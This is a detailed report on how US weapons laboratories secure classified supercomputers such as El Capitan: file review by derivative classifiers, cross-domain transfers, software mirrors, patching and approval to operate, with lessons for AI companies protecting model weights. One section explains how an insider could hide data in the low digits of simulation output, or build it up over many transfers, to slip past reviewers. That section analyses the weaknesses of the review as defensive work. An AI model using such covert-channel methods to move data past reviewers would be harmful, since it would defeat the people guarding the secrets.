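Derivative classifiers compare documents with official guides that list which facts are classified and at what level. They do not decide for themselves what should be secret. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes the job in detail. Candidates need a Q clearance, a nomination from their managers and proven knowledge of the subject they will review. They take a course and pass a test, then attend refresher training every year and retake the test every two years. Almost all classifiers are senior scientists or engineers who do this alongside their main work.

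A derivative classifier may not rule on subjects outside their expertise or on information that no guide covers, and may not declassify anything. They also do not check for export-controlled or personal information. Classifiers can face criminal penalties for deliberate or negligent errors, but are rarely punished for honest mistakes. Under the handbook, classifying information unnecessarily is also an error.

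An AI company could copy the tape server and the review software fairly easily, but it would have to write the guides from scratch. Reviewers would need to know, for example, whether a graph of training progress or the size of a model's layers counts as a secret. Without written answers they would have to guess, and would probably either block ordinary work or let secrets through.

### What reviewers can and can't catch

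Reviewers are well placed to catch honest mistakes, such as a log file that includes a weapon's dimensions, because they know the subject and the user is normally there to explain the file. They also look for unclassified facts that become classified when combined, which Sinkula calls classification by association.

In 2006 Livermore gave reviewers a program called MOLE to help them find text that is hard to see. It beeped when it found unusual characters or hidden lines. A hidden line ends with a code that makes the next line print on top of it, so an ordinary viewer never shows it. The current guide has reviewers open files in a text editor and does not mention MOLE.

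A determined insider could exploit several gaps. A large collection of harmless facts can be classified as a whole, but the review process has no step for comparing a new file with the user's earlier transfers, so secrets can build up over many transfers. The second review may also be less independent than it sounds, since the second person can simply look at the first reviewer's screen.

Reviewers also have little chance of finding information that someone has disguised. Suppose a file contains a table of a million simulation results, and an insider replaces the last three digits of each number with hidden data. The table would look normal but carry about 1.25 megabytes of hidden data. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in just 26 of those numbers. To check the digits, a reviewer would have to run the simulation again and compare the results.

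The service can only control files that people submit to it, and insiders at the laboratories have moved classified data out by other means.

### Moving a trillion-parameter model

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, so a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes. The table compares the sizes of several models with the stated capacities of Livermore's two inbound routes.

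| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | One-way link (1 terabyte) | Inbound tape (3 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 gigabytes | Fits | Fits |
| 500 billion | 2 | 1 terabyte | Fills it completely | Fits |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 terabyte | Fills it completely | Fits |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 terabytes | Too large in one piece | Fits |
| 2 trillion | 2 | 4 terabytes | Too large in one piece | Too large in one piece |

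Someone could still send the 2-terabyte model over the link in three or more pieces, collecting each one before sending the next. Under the old limit of 10 gigabytes per file, it would have taken 200 pieces. The link's capacity therefore makes importing a large model inconvenient, and increasing it would be fairly cheap. Someone could also carry the weights in on a storage device, which is how OpenAI's models reached Los Alamos.

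Getting the same weights out would be much harder. They are binary data, so the text-only rule bars them. A thief could technically satisfy that rule by encoding the weights as text. The usual method, Base64, turns every three bytes into four characters, which would make the file about 2.7 terabytes. That would still fit on the tape service, and MOLE would have found no unusual characters in it. But at 3,000 characters a page, the reviewers would have about 900 million pages of gibberish to check. They could not establish that it was unclassified, so they would have to reject it.

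Hiding the weights in ordinary results would be impractically slow. A thief who hid 1.25 megabytes in each table of a million numbers would need to get about 1.6 million tables past two reviewers. This kind of review therefore protects very large secrets much better than small ones. An AI company that adopted it could expect good protection for its weights, but much less for a password or a short description of a new training method.

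### Published guidance on transfers

A cross-domain solution is a system that moves data between networks with different security levels. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* explains that these systems must prevent both leaks from the classified side and attacks on it. Livermore's public procedures cover leaks much more thoroughly than attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) contains the most detailed public rules for comparison. The directorate is Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its rules don't bind American laboratories, but they cover the same task, including transfers by hand.

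| Safeguard | Livermore's public procedures | Australian guidance for secret systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incoming files | The user guards against them | Scan every file and quarantine any that fail |
| Approval to send a file out | Two derivative classifiers | A trusted person or system that the chief information security officer has authorised |
| Protection against changes after approval | The file stays in an area closed to the user | A digital signature, checked before the file leaves |
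| Checks on outgoing contents | Reviewers read the text | Search all text for keywords and check security markings |
| Outgoing files that fail | Delete and overwrite | Quarantine until someone reviews them |
| Records | The 2006 software logged each approved file's name, owner and type | Log every transfer and verify all the logs at least monthly |

Livermore's requirement for a second expert is stricter than the Australian rule, which would allow an authorised computer system to approve an export. Keyword searches take little effort but are easy to evade, and a specialist who understands the physics should catch much more. But Australia's monthly log checks could expose someone who sends out many small files over a long period. Quarantining a rejected file also preserves evidence that investigators might need, whereas Livermore's process destroys it. The two differ most in how they treat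 incoming files, which Livermore could scan automatically without slowing its users down much.

British guidance is moving further from reliance on a single barrier. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) for organisations whose attackers can find or buy unknown software flaws and combine several of them. The guidance warns against expecting one device between two networks to eliminate risk. The NCSC instead recommends a series of checks that gradually build confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. For new systems, six design principles replace the NCSC's earlier ones, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). By this standard, Livermore's one-way link would be only one part of a sound inbound route. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) likewise lists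 one-way links and content filters as common parts of the same system.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions. Its strategy for improving them, Raise the Bar, applies to all those that protect classified government information, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre, dates the main requirements document to July 2022. NSA distributes its detailed standards through Intelink, the government's internal information service, so outsiders can't compare Livermore's link with them.

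The standard products may not suit the laboratories well. Nick Bachicha, who led work on cross-domain transfers at Sandia, told colleagues that the national laboratories have "a unique problem set", different from that of the usual customer. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022) does not explain the difference, but the laboratories' files are a likely reason. Many government systems exchange messages in a fixed format, which a filter can check field by field. Scientists send source code, simulation output and notes in almost any form, and software can't easily tell whether these files reveal something about a weapon.

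Other parts of the government are replacing hand-carried media. DISA (2025), the agency that runs the US military's networks, announced that an approved cross-domain system would give its software developers a faster alternative to burning CDs. Livermore has made the same change for incoming files but still sends outgoing ones by tape. Sending outgoing files electronically would save an hour or two per file, but reviewers would still have to read each one first.

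## Software and support without an internet connection

El Capitan has no connection to the internet, so programmers can't install a software library as they would on an ordinary computer, with one command that downloads it and everything it needs from public websites. The machine also can't send error reports to its vendor automatically, and the vendor's engineers can't log in from their own offices. The laboratories instead maintain their own operating system and copy outside software onto the classified network. When they need a vendor's help with a fault, they can try to reproduce it on an unclassified machine.

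Supercomputer software is also harder to copy than most software. Programmers usually distribute it as source code, the human-readable text of a program, and each site compiles it for its own processors and network. Spack, an open-source project begun at Livermore, automates this work. According to its tutorial slides (Spack, 2026), fitting a program to the hardware can make it 10 to 100 times as fast. One compiled copy rarely suits everyone, because developers also need different builds of the same library.

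### One operating system for many machines

Since 2007 the laboratories have run their commodity clusters on the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS). TOSS is Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial operating system, with additions for supercomputers. *TOSS-2020* (León, D'Hooge and colleagues, 2020) reports that one version contained 5,002 packages, or separately installable pieces of software. Red Hat supplied 4,009 of them unchanged, a community collection supplied 707, and hardware vendors supplied 48. The laboratories built the other 238, just under 5%, themselves.

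Before El Capitan, Livermore's leading machines ran their vendors' operating systems. A new system's software could take a year or more to debug, and vendors often supplied few or no updates after the first few years. Similar bugs recurred on machines from different vendors.

León and colleagues tried TOSS on Lassen, Sierra's unclassified twin. They expected to make few changes, because TOSS already had newer versions of many of the same components. But the latest Red Hat kernel (the core of the operating system), network software and NVIDIA drivers did not work properly together, and the team had to go back through older versions to find a compatible set. Simple tests missed many of the faults. For example, a command to identify the graphics processors could succeed while more complicated operations kept failing.

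The request for proposals for El Capitan required a machine that could run the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS). Even so, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found it a challenge to get HPE to run TOSS the way the lab wanted. *The Tri-Lab Operating System Stack on Cray EX Supercomputers* (D'Hooge and Bertsch, 2023), by two Livermore engineers, describes one part of that work. Staff from Livermore and HPE installed TOSS on El Capitan's supporting servers at HPE's factory, then used it to test the servers before and after shipping.

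El Capitan was the first advanced technology system to run TOSS, which LLNL now uses throughout its computing centre. Trent D'Hooge, who leads El Capitan's system software, told LLNL that the choice put the laboratory "in charge of our own destiny" and meant it could run the machine for at least ten years. That is about twice the usual life of a leading machine. With TOSS, Livermore could keep El Capitan running even if HPE stopped updating its own software.

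The laboratory still depends on its suppliers for some software. El Capitan needs AMD's software for its processors and HPE's for its network. D'Hooge and Bertsch reported delays before the code repositories they used matched HPE's latest network software release. HPE's Cray compiler is proprietary, so TOSS does not include it.

### Starting jobs with Flux and Spindle

To run a large program on a shared supercomputer, users normally ask a scheduler for a number of nodes and an amount of time, and the scheduler launches the program when enough nodes are free. El Capitan uses a scheduler called Flux, and LeGendre and Bertsch describe El Capitan as the largest system yet to use it. Flux assigns each job both processors and space on the storage modules near those processors. When it detects a hardware fault, it can stop giving the affected node new work. Livermore's own staff write Flux, so those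 with clearances can debug it on the classified machine.

Livermore also developed Spindle, the tool that keeps large jobs from overwhelming the shared file system as they start. The laboratory tested it on El Capitan in jobs of up to about 4,000 nodes, using Pynamic, a benchmark that imitates a program with a great many libraries. It also had to tune Spindle for AI programs, which are often written in Python and open many small files when they start. Livermore warns users of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, that Spindle may change how their Python libraries load in large jobs.

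### Bringing software in with Spack

Livermore's weapons codes Ares and Hydra, which also simulate fusion experiments, each depend on dozens of outside software packages, and two incompatible packages can stop a code from compiling, according to Science & Technology Review (2023), the laboratory's magazine. The package manager Spack uses a recipe for each package that lists its versions, options, the other packages it needs and where to find the source code. *Spack Update* (Gamblin, 2023) reports that Spack cut the time needed to move Ares to a new kind of machine from two weeks to three hours.

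Spack normally downloads source code as it goes. For a machine without internet access, it can use a mirror, which is a directory containing all the source files in advance. Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* explains the commands, which would work like this for a classified machine:

1. **Resolve the dependencies outside.** The programmer lists the packages they want. Spack works out everything those packages need, chooses an exact version and set of options for each, and writes the result to a lock file. In an example from Spack's *Mirrors and Binary Caches Tutorial*, a request for one package grows to 76.
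2. **Fetch and check the sources.** Spack downloads the source code for every package in the lock file. It calculates a checksum for each download and compares it with the one in the recipe.
3. **Carry the files in.** The programmer packs the mirror into a single archive and sends it over the one-way link. A new installation also needs Spack itself and the packages that Spack uses to start up, which CEA's *Using spack*, a guide from France's atomic energy commission, handles with a second mirror.
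4. **Build inside.** The programmer tells Spack where the mirror is, and Spack compiles the packages from it. It can save the compiled results in a binary cache so that colleagues don't have to repeat the work.

These files are small compared with what the one-way link can carry. The compressed source code for TensorFlow, another large AI library, is about 2.4 gigabytes, according to *Fully self contained builds of complex C/C++/Python packages with Spack* (2026). That figure excludes support for NVIDIA graphics processors and for communication between nodes.

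Spack's manual shows a programmer creating the lock file on the isolated machine and copying it to a connected one, because the right versions and options depend on the target machine. A lock file copied out of El Capitan would have to pass two reviewers. A programmer can avoid that review by creating the file on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, which has the same processors. If the programmer forgets a package, the build fails on the classified machine and they have to go back to the unclassified side to fetch it.

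A matching checksum shows only that the source code hasn't changed since someone wrote the Spack recipe. If an attacker had planted malicious code in the official release by then, the checksum would still match and Spack would build it.

### Testing on each network

Software that works on one network can fail on another. *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022) describes how Sandia ran into this problem when it prepared to run Hydra. Sandia's support team had to build and check the libraries Hydra needs without seeing Hydra's source code, so it ran a standard set of tests on two important libraries. The communication software that Sandia's administrators supported caused bugs when Hydra ran, so the team built and maintained an alternative.

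Staff at the two laboratories also had to coordinate library versions by email and copy updates between their code repositories by hand, because each transfer required a two-factor login. They did this on unclassified networks that were connected electronically. A classified copy needs a further transfer and another round of tests.

Programmers usually automate such tests, so that a server compiles and checks a code after each change. Classified and unclassified networks can't share a server or code repository. Gamblin (2015) told colleagues at Oak Ridge that Livermore could consolidate such tools to one copy per network at best. Staff therefore have to install, patch and support every tool several times.

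Programmers can first test a change to a weapons code on an unclassified machine, using harmless inputs. After they transfer the code to a classified machine, they can run a second set of tests with the real weapon data. If something fails only in the second set, they can try to write an unclassified test that triggers the same fault, so that they catch it earlier next time. Lawson and colleagues planned to use Jacamar, a tool that runs each automatic test under the account of the person who requested it, so the test cannot open files that person has no right to see.

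### The route of a security patch

Suppose that someone finds a flaw in the Linux kernel and Red Hat releases a corrected version. El Capitan can't download it, so the correction has to go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TOSS release | The TOSS team adds Red Hat's fix to its next update and tests the whole system | Updates come out monthly, so up to about a month |
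| Transfer | Staff move the update to the classified network | 10 to 15 minutes by one-way link, or up to four hours by tape |
| Installation | Administrators update the nodes and restart them | Not public for El Capitan |

An order covering the Enterprise Secure Network, which links NNSA's classified sites, requires the monthly updates. Livermore tests each update with its Synthetic WorkLoad, a set of jobs meant to show whether the system is stable enough for regular use. The TOSS team also digitally signs every package, so administrators can check that nobody has altered it on the way.

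To install an update under TOSS 2, administrators killed every running job, spent up to a few hours updating the nodes that had their own disks, and then restarted the whole cluster. TOSS 3 introduced rolling updates, in which running jobs finish under the old version and new jobs start under the new one. A rolling update of the Jade cluster took no staff time, compared with four hours for the same update by hand, according to LLNL's *Further Automate Planned Cluster Maintenance to Minimize System Downtime during Maintenance Windows*. LLNL tries to avoid maintenance on Mondays and Fridays, when users are checking or preparing weekend runs, but makes an exception for rolling updates so that a cluster doesn't stay half-updated for long.

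Livermore does not publish when patches reach its classified machines. If it installs each monthly update promptly, routine fixes should arrive within one or two months of their public release. That would be similar to Fermilab, an unclassified particle physics laboratory. Under Fermilab's *SCF patching policy* (2023), many systems receive patches after about 30 days, and none should wait more than 60 days without special permission. Some supercomputers have permission to wait 90 or 180 days. So the air gap probably adds only hours, and most of the delay comes from testing and scheduling, which a connected supercomputer needs too.

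Fermilab installs critical patches immediately, but it is unclear how quickly Livermore can release an urgent TOSS update outside the monthly cycle. An outsider can't reach an unpatched classified machine over the internet, but a dishonest user or a malicious program brought in with other software could still exploit the flaw.

Major new versions take much longer. D'Hooge and Bertsch planned to start work in May 2023 on TOSS 5, which uses Red Hat's ninth major release. The earliest version LLNL lists is from November 2025. Gonsiorowski told users in March 2026 that Lynx, the new classified cluster, needed TOSS 5 and that the computing centre was still investigating the effects. According to Livermore Computing, the earlier change to TOSS 4 forced users to rebuild their own programs.

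### Reporting a fault to a vendor

When a program fails, the operating system can save a crash dump, a copy of what was in memory at that moment. If the program was running a weapons calculation, the dump might contain part of a weapon's design. It is also a binary file, so Livermore's reviewers would reject it, but they can release an error log, which is text.

Little is public about how the laboratories handle individual fault reports, but the rules leave three main options. The best is usually to reproduce the fault on an unclassified twin, where the vendor's engineers can see everything. Livermore gives its programmers modified compiler commands that correct common mistakes and work around known bugs. For a fault report, programmers can switch to HPE's original programming environment, which LeGendre and Bertsch recommend for reproducing bugs, so that HPE's engineers see the fault without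 Livermore's changes. The twin doesn't help if the fault appears only with classified data or only on more nodes than the twin has.

The second option is to bring in a vendor employee with a Q clearance, who can read the logs and dumps on site. But a modern machine contains software from many teams, and the person who wrote the faulty part may not have a clearance. The cleared employee then has to describe the problem to that person without revealing anything classified.

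Failing that, the user can cut a log down to the relevant lines, replace any sensitive names and numbers, and then submit it for review. These edits may remove the detail that would explain the fault, such as the size of an array that caused the program to run out of memory. If the engineers need more information, the user has to repeat the process.

Open source code helps the laboratories manage without the vendor. D'Hooge told Red Hat that having the same source code throughout the operating system lets Livermore debug problems much more quickly. On Lassen, León and colleagues found that copying very large blocks of data to the graphics processors had become much slower. They traced the delay to time an NVIDIA driver spent in the code of an unused file system. Removing the file system solved the problem, but without the driver's source code, they could not tell whether the driver or the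 file system was at fault.

### What control costs

Maintaining an operating system takes skilled people. LLNL offers the TOSS operating system without paid support, and suggests that it isn't right for computing centres that couldn't get a cluster running from an ordinary Red Hat disc. Almost every group in LLNL's own computing centre has someone who contributes to TOSS. The laboratory has not published what this work costs.

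The arrangement still seems worthwhile for the laboratories because they have spread the work over three sites and four generations of commodity clusters, and would have to do much of the same testing and transfer for a vendor's operating system. It would make less sense for an organisation with a single isolated machine.

An AI company could not simply adopt TOSS, because Livermore shares it only within the extended NNSA community. It could start from Red Hat, as TOSS does, and would have to add relatively little code. The harder part would be testing which versions of the kernel, drivers and libraries work together, and retesting whenever one of them changed.

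### AI libraries

AI software changes much faster than an operating system with monthly updates, and some libraries release new versions every week. Each version also has to be compatible with other software. For example, most users install PyTorch as a wheel, a precompiled package that works only with particular versions of Python and the GPU software. AMD's *Release notes* list three versions of PyTorch for a single release of its GPU software.

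Livermore supports only some of these combinations. It says that AMD's processors need PyTorch 2.7 or later, and that users who want a combination it doesn't supply may have to build it from source. For ordinary processors, Livermore provides PyTorch 2.4.0 with one version of Python and 2.7.0 with another.

Livermore limits the work by preparing a single set of packages for everyone. The set, called WEAVE, is a Spack-based Python environment that users can run but not alter. *WEAVE Environment & WEAVE Badging Program* (Muryanto, 2025) lists it as available on the collaboration, restricted and classified networks. It includes several AI packages that are hard to build, according to LLNL's *WEAVE Newsletter 001* (2024). On El Capitan, Livermore's users get PyTorch 2.7 from it. Researchers get a set that works, but if they need something newer, they have to wait for the next edition or build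 their own.

For more recent packages, LLNL runs a shared cache on its unclassified network. When a user installs a Python package through the cache, it keeps a copy for other users. The laboratory copies the cache to the classified network once a day, along with JavaScript packages and Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A new library can therefore be ready for classified use within about a day of its first download, far sooner than with a manual Spack mirror.

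LLNL now recommends PyTorch's public wheels, which are prebuilt packages, for its AMD machines, including El Capitan. El Capitan can't download them from PyTorch's website, so they presumably come from a copy on the classified network. Using the wheels saves users a difficult build, but it means running software that someone outside the laboratory compiled. Reading the source code would not reveal anything added during compilation.

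Daily copying also leaves little time to discover a malicious package before it reaches the classified side. Fermilab's 30-day delay gives other users a month to find such problems first. Applying the same delay to AI libraries would leave researchers a month behind, and they would wait just as long for bug fixes unless staff made exceptions.

Lawson and colleagues could not find every Python package they needed in Spack, so they used Miniconda, a small installer from the company Anaconda. Livermore will not renew its Anaconda licence when it expires in 2027, and Gonsiorowski told users that the laboratory would block Anaconda's paid download channels from February of that year. Users will have to find other sources for those packages, and anything they use for classified work will need testing there again. Tools that depend on a vendor's online service are even harder to bring in. Livermore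 supports GitLab Duo, an AI assistant for programmers, only on its unclassified networks.

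## Approval to operate and outside inspection

Before a finished machine on a secure network can begin classified work, a government official must grant an authorization to operate, a formal decision to accept the risk of running a computer system. The laboratory prepares the evidence for that decision, and several outside bodies later inspect how well the laboratory manages its security.

### Who approves a machine

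Contractors run the three laboratories for the government. Under Department of Energy Order 205.1D (2024), only a federal employee can be an authorizing official, so a contractor can't approve its own computers. At a weapons laboratory, the official typically works in NNSA's field office, whose staff supervise the contractor on site. New officials must complete a training course within 60 days and repeat it every year.

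The approving official has an interest in saying yes, because NNSA needs the weapons calculations and a refusal delays the agency's own work. But the official also takes formal responsibility for the risk, which gives them a reason to read the evidence closely. An AI company that approved its own cluster would have the same interest in saying yes, but no government employee would have to answer for the decision.

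### How the decision is made

The department follows a process designed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian agencies. For a classified machine it works roughly like this:

1. Staff categorise the system. They rate the harm as low, moderate or high if someone disclosed its data, altered the data or put the machine out of action.
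2. They choose controls to match those ratings. A control is a single safeguard, such as two-factor login or a rule about who may enter the machine room.
3. They write a security plan that describes how the machine meets each control. They also list its known weaknesses, with a date for fixing each one.
4. Assessors test the controls. The order also requires attempted break-ins on some systems, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends.
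5. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to approve the machine, with or without conditions.
6. Staff monitor the machine. They test their plans for emergencies and security incidents every year, and a significant change can require a new approval.

An official can approve a machine with known weaknesses. Staff may fix a weakness within a period set by their own site's plan, add it to the list of future repairs, or record it in a letter accepting the risk. Berkeley Lab, which has no classified systems, used a similar letter under the previous version of the order. Each year its staff described to site management the main risks they had decided to accept.

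An official can also extend an approval by up to a year for certain reasons. One is that the site plans to dispose of the system, which would apply to a supercomputer near the end of its life. Another is that contract problems have delayed the system's security assessment, in which case the machine keeps running on the basis of an older inspection.

### The governing documents

The department treats all its classified computers as national security systems, a legal category with stricter rules than apply to ordinary government computers. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, writes those rules. Its Instruction 1253 explains how to categorise a system and choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53.

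Civilian agencies usually give a system one overall rating, based on the most serious harm a breach or failure could cause. Instruction 1253 keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A weapons computer could therefore need the strongest protection against leaks but only moderate protection against interruptions, since a delayed simulation does less damage than a stolen weapon design.

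| Document | Version | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DOE Order 205.1 | 205.1D, April 2024 | Who may approve a system, and on what terms |
| NNSA Supplemental Directive 205.1 | 205.1A, September 2024, changed in April 2025 | NNSA's own minimum rules, including rules for weapons, factory equipment and subcontractors |
| CNSS Instruction 1253 | 2022 revision | How to categorise a classified system and choose its controls |
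| NIST SP 800-53 | Revision 5, 2020, with minor updates since | The catalogue of controls |
| NIST SP 800-234 | May 2026 | Adjustments for supercomputers |

A new rule binds a laboratory only after the government adds it to the laboratory's contract. The government added Order 205.1D to Los Alamos's contract in October 2024, five months after the department approved the order (Department of Energy, 2025). It added the April 2025 change to NNSA's directive in July 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026).

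The goal of Order 205.1D is for every application to have its own defences, as if anyone on the internet could reach it. This is almost the opposite of relying on an air gap. Livermore's plan to divide its classified network internally is a step toward the same goal.

The order also requires sites to drop one-time codes and other login methods that don't resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or code. But Livermore's published instructions for its classified machines describe a PIN followed by a one-time code. This may be a deliberate exception, since an authorizing official can waive a requirement and phishing is much harder on a network that outsiders can't reach.

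In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-12, that changes how the government oversees national security systems. NIST's standards are now the minimum for all of them unless CNSS decides otherwise, and the director of the National Security Agency can issue binding emergency orders to any federal agency, according to the National Law Review. These orders can require immediate changes to how a system runs, so a laboratory could have to change a classified machine even if its own authorizing official was satisfied with it. Agencies must also update an inventory of their national security systems every year, as HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports.

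### Why supercomputers need different rules

NIST's catalogue of safeguards has to work for ordinary office computers, where one person usually works on one machine. A supercomputer job may run on thousands of nodes at once, and a safeguard that briefly interrupts one node can delay all the others.

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, proposes dividing a supercomputer into four zones so that each can have rules that suit its work. Users log in through the access zone and run their jobs in the computing zone. Administrators control the machine from the management zone, and the storage zone holds the files.

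NIST followed this with an overlay, a set of adjustments to its standard controls. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 287 controls that NIST recommends for systems of moderate risk, adds a limit on simultaneous login sessions, and gives special advice for 60 of the resulting 288. Staff from all three weapons laboratories helped write the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which also adjusts 60 controls.

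The 2025 draft describes how several common safeguards interfere with parallel jobs:

- **Automatic logout.** A node can appear idle while it waits for another node to finish its share of a calculation. Logging the user out at that point can leave the whole job hanging. The draft recommends keeping access open until the job ends. Locking the screen at the user's desk reduces the risk.
- **Logging.** When a program runs on many nodes, each of them may record the same event. The draft advises operators to remove duplicates and to log the management zone in the most detail and the computing zone in the least. It warns that cutting records of administrators' actions could be riskier than cutting other logs.
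- **Encryption between nodes.** The draft considers this impractical for now on many machines. Operators can instead keep the traffic on a private network that outside computers can't address.
- **Scans for viruses and software flaws.** If thousands of nodes scan the same shared files for viruses, they repeat each other's work and slow the storage system. Scans for known software flaws also add to the load, but where many nodes are identical, checking one of them for flaws may be enough.

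These exceptions make the inside of the machine easier to attack. A user who has logged in with two factors may move between nodes without logging in again, and an intruder who took over that user's session could do the same. The intruder might also find unencrypted traffic and leave fewer traces in the logs. Strong login protection therefore matters more on a supercomputer than on an office network.

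The overlay doesn't automatically bind classified machines, and its moderate baseline is probably too weak on its own to protect weapon secrets. It is still a useful public starting point for an AI company. The overlay mentions protecting AI models as one of its purposes, and training jobs have the same trouble with interruptions because their processors also work in step. Its rule that operators should clear a graphics processor's memory before giving the processor to another user applies directly to model weights.

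### The published settings for TOSS

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes security settings for TOSS, the laboratories' operating system. It based them on its general rules for operating systems, according to NIST's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 4 STIG Benchmark* (2023). STIG Viewer's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 4 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) lists 226 rules in the February 2026 version, of which 15 are high severity, 202 medium and 9 low.

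Each rule comes with a test, usually a command an inspector can run, and instructions for fixing a failure. The *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack STIG V2R5*, as reproduced by STIG-A-View, includes a rule against logging in directly from outside the cluster as "root", the user with unrestricted access. Administrators have to log in under their own names first, so that the logs show who did what. Sites can depart from several of the rules if they document the reason with their security officer.

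DISA relaxed one rule for supercomputers. STIG Viewer's *General Purpose Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets the ordinary limit at ten simultaneous sessions per account. STIG-A-View's *TOSS must limit the number of concurrent sessions to 256* explains that TOSS allows up to 256 because supercomputer tools often expect to open many sessions at once. Some of those tools could fail in normal use under the ordinary limit.

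Other rules fit supercomputers less well. The *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 4 Security Technical Implementation Guide*, as listed by STIG Viewer in May 2025, requires a log entry for every successful or failed attempt to open a file. If a program started one process on each of El Capitan's 44,544 processors and each process opened 1,000 files, the rule, taken literally, would produce about 45 million log entries before the calculation began.

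The same list forbids Kerberos logins except for documented mission needs. Sandia's scientists use Kerberos tickets to reach El Capitan, so Livermore would need an exception if it applied the list in full. But DISA wrote the settings for the Defense Department, and they don't show how NNSA has configured its own machines.

### How long approval takes

The clearest public figure is for an unclassified system. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* reports that a team replaced an older network with the new Enterprise Research Network in seven months instead of the usual 18 to 24. The seven months included obtaining the authorization to operate and moving more than 30 customers' systems and 450 devices. The team saved time by gathering requirements while building the network, with help from 78 people in 12 departments.

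Approval may well take longer for classified systems, but there is little public evidence. Security approval was still pending for the classified version of the laboratories' code-testing service a year after the unclassified version was running. El Capitan entered regular production six months after its move, but this is a poor guide to approval time because much of that period went on testing and staff could have begun the approval work earlier.

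An official can shorten the wait by granting a conditional approval, which lets a machine start work while staff finish the less urgent repairs. The official can then grant a full approval for the rest of the original period.

### Who inspects the laboratories

After a machine is approved, five bodies share the work of checking its security.

| Inspector | Works for | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Its contractor | Tests its own controls and monitors its subcontractors |
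| NNSA field office | NNSA | Supervises the contractor and contributes to its annual performance evaluation |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Department of Energy, outside NNSA | Provides independent oversight of the department's cybersecurity |
| Inspector General | Department of Energy, independent of its managers | Audits the department's programmes and recommends changes |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Audits NNSA and tracks whether it carries out recommendations |

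Only the authorizing official decides whether a machine may run. The Inspector General and GAO can publish embarrassing findings, but they can't order a laboratory to turn off a computer.

In August 2025 the Inspector General reported on unclassified cybersecurity at 29 Department of Energy sites. The sites had closed 19 of the 63 recommendations made in 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025). The 44 still open included some that addressed weaknesses in risk management. These totals cover the whole department, so they don't show how the weapons laboratories compare with its other sites.

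The audit did not cover classified machines, but its findings matter for them too. Livermore copies software packages to its classified side every day, so an altered program on a poorly protected unclassified server could reach the classified machines.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) measured NNSA and its seven site contractors against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for security risks and planning how to monitor them. For ordinary computer systems, which include the weapons design computers, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices and the contractors had fully adopted three. Neither NNSA nor the contractors had a complete strategy for continuous monitoring, and GAO concluded that this limited their ability to respond to new threats.

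NNSA had not fully adopted any of the six practices for operational technology (factory machinery and building control systems). Building control systems can run the pumps and cooling towers that a supercomputer needs, so an attacker who couldn't reach El Capitan might still be able to stop it by interfering with its cooling. A year later, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that NNSA was still trying to inventory its vulnerable equipment.

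GAO also found that three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. NNSA's 2024 directive requires this oversight and makes it part of the contractors' annual evaluation.

The public gets only totals and general findings, though inquiries into individual losses have sometimes revealed more. There is good reason to keep a classified machine's security plan and list of unrepaired weaknesses secret, because they would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether an official was right to approve a particular machine.

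### Does approval measure security or paperwork?

GAO made nine recommendations in 2022, and NNSA agreed with all nine. NNSA planned to issue its revised cybersecurity directive by April 30, 2023, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA plans to finalize new cybersecurity directive in April agency tells GAO*. NNSA missed that date, and in May 2023 GAO found that the agency had not fully carried out any of the nine recommendations. The revised directive came out in September 2024 and replaced one from 2017. GAO had recommended a review at least every three years.

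GAO has since closed all nine recommendations as implemented, mostly because NNSA produced new directives, plans and guidance. It closed the one on missing monitoring strategies after NNSA instructed its sites to develop them, as the recommendation had asked. Because that closure was based on an instruction, it is weak evidence that a site would notice an intruder.

Hemant Baidwan, vice chair of the council of federal security chiefs from 2024 to 2026, has raised similar doubts about the government as a whole. He told GovCIO Media & Research, in *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, that some agencies are ready for the rules in NSPM-12 but many others still have incomplete inventories, scattered logs and tools that don't work together. An agency can't properly assess a computer that is missing from its inventory.

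Checking a machine's settings gives better evidence than checking its documents, because an inspector can see whether a safeguard is turned on. Inspectors can still end up checking for compliance without considering whether the rules improve security. The TOSS rules include one about covering cameras, which has little relevance to a rack of processors. They also require a new password at least every 60 days, while the Department of Energy's order forbids routine password changes once a system requires phishing-resistant login.

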